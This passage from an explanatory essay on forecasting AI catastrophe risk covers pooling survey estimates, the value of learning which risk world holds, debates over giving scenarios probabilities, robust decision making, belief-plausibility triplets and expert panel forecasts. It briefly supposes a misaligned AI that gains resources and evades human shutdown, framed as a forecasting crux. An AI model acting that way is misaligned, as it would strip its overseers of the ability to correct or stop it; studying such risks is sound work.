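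If temperament explains part of the pattern, the right adjustment would be smaller, and the answer could lie between 9.6% and 17.3%. One defender of geometric means thought the essay's real fault was the independence assumption, and would have pooled the respondents' own totals by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 2.3%. That figure still looks low as a summary of this group, because by Bates's account nearly every respondent put the risk above 1.6%.

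These figures are weak evidence of the actual risk, because the 42 respondents chose to answer a survey about AI risk on websites where people worry about it. A different group would have given different numbers. In researcher Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk, all 44 who gave an estimate put the risk above 1.6%, and their typical answer was between 20% and 40%.

### Learning which world it is

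The strongest part of the essay is its advice to find out whether the risk is high or low. That advice doesn't depend on the 1.6%. Bates describes buying a house in a neighborhood where one in ten houses catches fire each year. A builder mentions that houses wired by an electrician named Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest only 1%. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. An insurer pricing a one-year policy needs only the 10% average. The buyer would much rather know who did the wiring, because a house wired by Smith needs rewiring at once and any other house needs almost nothing.

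The spread also changes the forecast over longer periods. A buyer who treats the 10% as an independent risk each year will expect a 41% chance of a fire within five years. But as with the stars, one unknown fact affects every year's risk, so the real chance is 22%. Most of the houses are safe every year, and most of the fires would happen in Smith's.

An invented AI example shows what such knowledge could be worth. Suppose the overall risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a long pause in AI development would halve it. A government considers the cost of the pause as bad as 5 percentage points of risk, so at 10% the benefit and the cost are equal. Now suppose the 10% is made up of a 20% chance that the risk is 46% and an 80% chance that it is 1%. A government that could find out which was true would pause only if the risk was 46%. Pausing would then remove 23 points of risk at a cost equivalent to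 5, a net gain of 18. Because there is a 20% chance of this, the knowledge is worth 3.6 points on average. By comparison, discovering that the overall risk was really 12% would make the pause worth only 1 point more than its cost.

If the two possible risks were 9% and 11% and equally likely, finding out which was right would be worth only a quarter of a point. The value of the research therefore depends on how far apart the possible worlds are, and the survey can't show that because Bates asked each respondent for only one number per question. One person might answer 50% because they think the outcome depends on events nobody could predict, like a coin toss in 2040. Another might give the same answer because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and they don't know which. Research could help the second person a great deal and the first hardly at all. The range of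 results in the simulation measures how much the respondents disagree, after mixing their answers, so it is weak evidence that humanity has a 50% chance of living in a world with a risk below 3%.

It also matters whether people can change which world they are in. One critic imagined that three-quarters of experts think safe AI is hopeless and a quarter think it is easy. If the difficulty is a fixed fact about the technology, work on safety may achieve little in either case. But the experts might expect safe AI to be hopeless if careless developers can build AGI, and easy if only well-funded, careful ones can. Then a policy that stopped careless developers from building AGI could move the world from the hopeless group to the easy one, and the same survey answers would be a reason to do more.

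The essay is inconsistent about which question to investigate first. In one passage Bates names the chance that alignment turns out to be easy. His more detailed comparison of low-risk and high-risk simulations favors containment, which is whether people could stop a misaligned system that had already gained some resources. Self-described experts and everyone else also disagreed more about containment than about any other question. The experts gave about a three in four chance that people would fail to stop such a system, while the others gave about even odds. The best crux in Rosenberg and colleagues' project was similar and concerned AI systems evading shutdown. Two quite different methods therefore led to a similar question, which experiments can partly answer.

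## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities

The government deciding whether to pause AI development needed to know how likely each risk was. Few published sets of AI scenarios could have provided this information, because their writers usually describe several futures, call them all plausible and deliberately leave out the probabilities.

### The case against numbers

Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, advised planners not to give scenarios probabilities, because managers would then be tempted to take only the most likely one seriously. In the earlier example with four clusters, a manager who did this would prepare for stalled progress and ignore nearly all of the risk.

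A number can also look more reliable than the judgment behind it. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' estimated date for the full automation of labor also shifted, from 2164 to 2116, between two rounds of the same survey.

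These are good reasons to publish numbers carefully. Listing each scenario's contribution to the risk beside its probability would help the manager who looks only at the most likely case, and a wide range would show how unstable an estimate is. The case for publishing no numbers is weaker, because the manager still has to decide how much to spend on each scenario, and that decision implicitly gives each one a weight.

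In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) raise the more basic objection that nobody can list the harms AI might cause. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often it will happen. Some harms from advanced AI have never happened and nobody has imagined them, so nobody can assign them probabilities. People also tend to infer future dangers only from past ones.

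A forecaster can add a catch-all category for unlisted harms, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 100%, but an insurer can't use it to decide what to price, nor a government to decide what to stockpile. Carpenter and colleagues accept that much of the uncertainty will remain, but propose a way to reduce it. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes, insurance underwriters estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost, and the two groups repeat the process. Each round moves some harms from "never imagined" to "imagined but not yet seen".

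Their model for this comes from insurance. The total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event, so

expected loss per year = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

Until someone wrote the story, the underwriters' expected loss did not include the event it describes. If they then thought the event would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, it would add $200 million a year to the expected loss.

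The US government already runs half of this process for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. It didn't ask how likely the attack was. Carpenter and colleagues would add that probability, and they want the underwriters to stay independent of the people who write the scenarios. That seems wise, since people who have just worked through a vivid story tend to overestimate its probability.

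### The climate precedent

Climate scientists argued about whether to give scenarios probabilities long before AI forecasters did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, grouped into four families. It declined to say how likely any of them was. The next year it used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius by 2100.

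Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, argued in the journal *Nature* in May 2001 that policymakers needed to know whether 5.8 degrees of warming was a remote possibility or a serious one, and that they would guess if the experts didn't tell them. They could easily guess badly, for example by treating every temperature in the range as equally likely, which would imply a 52% chance of more than 3.5 degrees. The extremes should be less likely than the middle, because reaching the top of the range takes both high emissions and a climate that reacts strongly to them. Schneider combined a handful of the scenarios with various climate models, weighting them equally, and showed that the share of results above 3.5 degrees depended heavily on which models he used.

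Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in July. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, whereas future emissions depend on what societies choose to do over a century that can't be repeated. In their view, experts who assigned probabilities to those choices would only be hiding the uncertainty behind their own opinions.

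An estimate published later in July supported Schneider's prediction. In *Science*, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and estimated a 90% chance of between 1.7 and 4.9 degrees of warming from 1990 to 2100 without climate policies. The scenario writers had never said that the scenarios were equally likely, but Wigley and Raper had to assume some probabilities to produce their estimate.

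Grübler and Nakicenovic were still right about scenarios that depend on the decision-maker's own choice. A government choosing its climate policy gains little from a probability that it will choose a strict one. It needs to know what is likely to happen under each policy. Experts can answer much of this objection by giving probabilities conditional on the government's choice, though the choices of other governments remain hard to predict.

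A second dispute shows how a scenario without a probability can be mistaken for the expected outcome. RCP8.5, published in 2011, is a climate scenario in which emissions rise for the rest of the century. Its emissions were near the top of the range in earlier studies that assumed no climate policy, but many later papers, and much of the press coverage of them, called it "business as usual". In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading. The scenario required about a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and existing policies pointed to roughly 3 degrees of warming instead of 5. Hausfather and Peters wanted scenario developers to say how likely such futures were.

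Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended the scenario later that year. They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it and that it was still useful for planning up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters disputed their figures for emissions from land use. Both sides could be partly right, since a path can match the past 15 years and still be a poor guide to 2100. In 2021 the IPCC said the likelihood of such high emissions was low, but that natural feedbacks could still push carbon dioxide to similar levels.

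An extreme scenario can be worth keeping even if it is unlikely. An engineer designing a sea wall, for example, should want to know about it. The trouble came when readers mistook the extreme case for the expected one, and a label such as "about a 5% chance without new policies" would have made that mistake much harder to make. AI forecasters have had a mild version of the same problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues, for instance, had to add a note that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median.

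### Choosing the scenarios already weights them

Leaving out probabilities doesn't make a set of scenarios neutral. In 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published four scenarios in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It treats all four as plausible and gives no probabilities. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, tells five stories with two endings each, also without probabilities. In one story, Plateau, AI hits technical limits.

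People who know little about a subject tend to start by giving each listed outcome the same probability, as the experiments on partitions showed. A reader who did this with AI scenarios would get different estimates from different lists without any difference in the evidence about AI. The reader would give a stall 25% after reading the OECD's list and a plateau 20% after reading CFG's. Counting CFG's ten endings instead would lower the second figure to 10%, because a huge training run ends the plateau in one of Plateau's two endings.

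CFG's account of its method shows where such weights come from. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine, such as whether AI can automate AI research, whether anyone knows how to align very capable systems and whether countries sign a safety treaty. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations. The team then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and described four exclusions:

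- no automated AI research and no reliable alignment method, because alignment matters less if AI stays weak;
- an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because governments would not see enough at stake;
- one developer a year ahead of everyone while the United States is only narrowly ahead of China, unless there is a treaty;
- powerful models that anyone can download, but no large-scale misuse.

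Applying all four exclusions would leave 210 combinations. The share in which AI automates AI research would rise from half to 80%. The team might think 80% is about right, but it never had to say so, and one of the two exclusions that raised the share was based on relevance, not likelihood.

CFG says it left out the fourth of these combinations "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios. That makes sense for finding out where defenses are weak. But an official who uses the set to decide whether to ban downloadable models won't see the futures where a ban would do the most harm, which are those where the models are powerful and people use them well.

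Writers also express probabilities informally in the surrounding text. CFG says that futures without disruption are unlikely. The UK's GO-Science finds that AI systems will "likely" be more autonomous by 2030 than they are now. These are forecasts, but they are harder to check than numerical ones because readers can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 95%.

### Policies that do tolerably in every cluster

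A decision-maker can sometimes manage without precise probabilities. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method called *robust decision making*. An analyst uses a computer model to test several policies in hundreds or thousands of futures, then looks, often using scenario discovery, for the conditions in which a promising policy fails. The analyst revises the policy to cope with those conditions and tests it again. The aim is to find a policy that performs tolerably in every cluster, even if it isn't the best policy in any of them.

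One way to compare policies is by *regret*, which is a policy's cost in a cluster minus the cost of the best policy for that cluster. The costs below are invented and include both the policy and any damage from AI.

| Policy | Progress stalls | Slow progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| Set up inspections and emergency powers | 10 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
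| Limit AI development now | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50 |

If progress is fast, waiting leads to a loss of 100 and the best policy to a loss of 30, so waiting has a regret of 70. Inspections never have a regret above 10, so they are the robust choice.

Probabilities come back in at the end, but it is enough to know which range they fall in. Suppose slow progress has a 20% chance. Inspections then have the lowest average cost as long as the chance of fast progress is between 10% and 74%. Two officials who put that chance at 15% and 60% can agree on inspections without agreeing on the forecast. Someone who puts it at 5% should still prefer to wait, and choosing a robust policy without any probabilities would hide that disagreement.

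The method is also sensitive to which clusters are in the table. A fourth cluster might be one in which a future government abuses the emergency powers, with regrets of 0 for waiting, 80 for inspections and 90 for limits. Adding it would raise the maximum regret for inspections to 80, and waiting would then have the lowest maximum, at 70. This change would occur even if the chance of abuse were one in a thousand. Ranking policies by their worst case in effect gives that case all the weight, so an analyst has to judge how probable a remote future is when deciding whether to include it.

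### Belief and plausibility

Another proposal is to replace the single probability with several numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

| Question | Answer |
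|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? | 1/6 |
| How likely is a star? | 1/3 |
| How far is a star still possible, given what you know? | 4/6 |

The first answer is the *belief* in a star, which counts only the side that certainly has one. The middle answer is a probability based on the three sides you have seen. The last is the *plausibility* of a star, which counts every side that might have one. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from ignorance, and it closes once you have seen every side. With a familiar die, the only uncertainty is chance, but Lohn thinks uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mainly ignorance.

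An expert's view becomes a triplet: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The die gives [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Very different triplets can give the same probability. For example, [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 25%. An expert who reports the first knows all there is to know and sees a one in four chance, while an expert who reports the second has almost no evidence either way.

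Lohn applies this to the worried participants and skeptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, whose estimates he gives as 0.25 and 0.001. Both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The skeptics would then have a strong case against it (a triplet of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]), while the worried group would be almost entirely ignorant ([0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]). He offers this only as a mathematical possibility, and the groups' arguments suggest that their beliefs did differ, but the original question could not have revealed the difference.

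The formula for probability rests on an unstated assumption, because it leaves out the unknown part entirely. If you assumed instead that each unseen side had an even chance of a star, the die's probability would be 42%. The same assumption would raise the ignorant expert's probability from 25% to almost 50%. Lohn likens ignorance to an even starting guess, which fits these higher figures better than it fits his formula. This strengthens his case that a lone probability can be hard to interpret, but it also means that converting between triplets and probabilities requires an extra judgment.

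Combining experts' estimates requires more judgments. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on how the analyst handles conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| The rest of each expert's view | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
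|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4% | 4% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Different techniques can give very different results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. He recommends that officials keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

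Giving an official three possible probabilities instead of one can show whether more research could help. Suppose some sides of a die are hidden, rolling a star would cost you $100, and insurance against it costs $30. If the die has one star, your expected loss is about $17, so the insurance isn't worth buying. If it has two or more, the insurance is worth buying. It is therefore worth paying a small amount to see the hidden sides first, which is obvious from the three probabilities but not from "33%".

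But if you have to decide now, the triplet doesn't settle whether to insure. You expect to lose $17 if you go by belief, which means you shouldn't insure, but $67 if you go by plausibility, which means you should. To choose, you need some way to decide how much the ignorance counts, and a probability is one way to do it. Lohn suggests that large plausibility figures may motivate stronger policies, but ignorance raises the plausibility of every outcome. For the expert with almost no evidence, catastrophe has a plausibility of 99.7%, and the absence of catastrophe has 99.9%. Probabilities also have an established scoring system. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may prove less accurate, since analysts have had less practice with them, and argues for them mainly as a clearer way to describe risk.

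### Questions that tell scenarios apart

Peter Scoblic, a researcher on strategic foresight, and Philip Tetlock proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that planners write widely differing scenarios and, for each one, choose short-term questions whose answers would suggest that the world was moving toward it. Forecasters would then put probabilities on the answers. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of a whole scenario for 2040 directly, and the answers would arrive soon enough to score the forecasts.

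In an invented example, a planner gives a plateau a probability of 30%, gradual progress 50% and fast progress 20%. The planner thinks the chance that AI systems will pass a demanding test of independent research by the end of next year is 5% in the plateau scenario, 40% in the gradual one and 90% in the fast one, which makes it 39.5% overall. A pass would raise the probability of fast progress from 20% to 46%, and a failure would cut it to 3%. If skilled forecasters put the chance of a pass at 60%, the planner can raise the probability of fast progress to about 29% before the result is known.

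That last step shows that the proposal still relies on probabilities for scenarios, though it makes them easier to correct. It also works only for questions whose answers differ between scenarios. Forecasters need other evidence to distinguish futures that look alike for two years and then diverge, such as rapid progress that ends well and rapid progress that ends badly.

Cheap AI forecasts make the approach more practical. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which a team of superforecasters would have charged thousands of dollars and taken weeks to answer. An institution could afford to ask hundreds of questions per scenario and update the forecasts daily. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which several language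 models forecast catastrophic risks in a similar way. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges, and the planner's 5%, 40% and 90% are all conditional. They are also hard to score, because only one of the three scenarios will come true.

### Probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has gone furthest in putting numbers on AI scenarios. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people who work at AI companies and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030:

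- *slow progress*: AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard problems in a new way;
- *moderate progress*: AI can run research laboratories with some human help and manage projects that last several days;
- *rapid progress*: AI matches or surpasses the best people at research, programming, writing and management, and robots can do housework in any home.

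In February 2026, 231 experts, 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public gave these median answers, which need not add up to 100%:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 24% | 50% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 26% | 54% | 15% |
| Public | 28% | 49% | 20% |

These figures are the experts' forecasts of what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for the world, not the probability of each scenario. Suppose one expert is sure that the evidence will be mixed and that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 20% chance of an unmistakable leap, in which case everybody will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 20%, but only the second thinks there is a 20% chance of a transformed world. *Introducing LEAP* first presented an earlier result as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers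 objected, the institute changed the wording to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

The three scenarios cover every outcome only because respondents must pick the best match. One critic complained that even the slow scenario was very ambitious and that the list had no place for a stall. One of the researchers replied that a stall would still match "slow" best, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. That view is more plausible by late 2026, given AI's progress in programming and mathematics. The slow scenario now has to cover everything from an immediate halt to several more years of modest gains.

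Probabilities also differ between surveys. Karger and colleagues report that economists gave a 47% probability to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. The median economist in that survey gave rapid progress 10%, while the median economist on LEAP gave it 20% at about the same time. The samples differed, but both were made up of accomplished economists, so an official shouldn't give much weight to a 10-point difference between the probabilities of any two scenarios.

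Some of the LEAP panel's answers are hard to reconcile. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a 25% chance that it will be by 2039. Together these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Yet the panel also expected 20% of its members to choose the rapid progress scenario in 2030, and that scenario involves more than the institute's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work. The wording may explain the discrepancy, since a scenario can be the best match without having fully arrived, and 20% of the panel is not a majority. The discrepancy is another reason not to treat the 20% for rapid progress as a plain probability.

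### What the conditional forecasts add

The panel also forecasts what would happen in each scenario. The table combines median expert answers from two Forecasting Research Institute publications, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

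| Forecast | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US cybercrime losses reported in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Anyone who distrusts the panel's view of how fast AI will progress can keep these answers and change the probabilities of the scenarios. The experts' figure for a catastrophe by 2050 is 2% when no scenario is specified. If the February medians, scaled to add up to 100%, are used as the scenarios' probabilities, rapid progress contributes about 1.1 percentage points of that and slow progress 0.25. The remainder implies a risk of about 1.3% under moderate progress. A reader who gives rapid progress 70% and moderate progress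 30% would get an overall risk of 3.9% instead of 2%.

This calculation is rough because it combines medians and treats shares of the panel as probabilities. But there is good reason to want different weights, since Todd found that superforecasters and experts have both underestimated recent progress. An official would need the three scenarios to correct for that, and the numbers attached to them to see how much the correction changes the 2%.

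A world with rapid AI progress probably also has more investment, tenser relations between countries and different laws, and the experts' answers reflect all of these. The gap between the columns therefore doesn't measure the effect of a government speeding AI up or slowing it down. To judge a policy, an official would need forecasts that assume the policy as well as the scenario. Karger and colleagues asked for some of these, and economists expected support for retraining to raise the share of adults in the labor force by one percentage point in a rapid-progress world.

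Scenarios may also explain little of the uncertainty in a forecast. In the economic survey, differences between the rapid scenario and the other two accounted for only about 5% of the variance in all the experts' forecasts of economic growth in 2030. The other 95% lay within the scenarios, mostly in each expert's own uncertainty about what would follow. So even if a finance minister had accurate probabilities for the scenarios, or knew which one would come true, they would learn little about growth in 2030. The same scenarios make a much bigger difference to forecasts of catastrophe, for which the median risk is five times as high under rapid progress.
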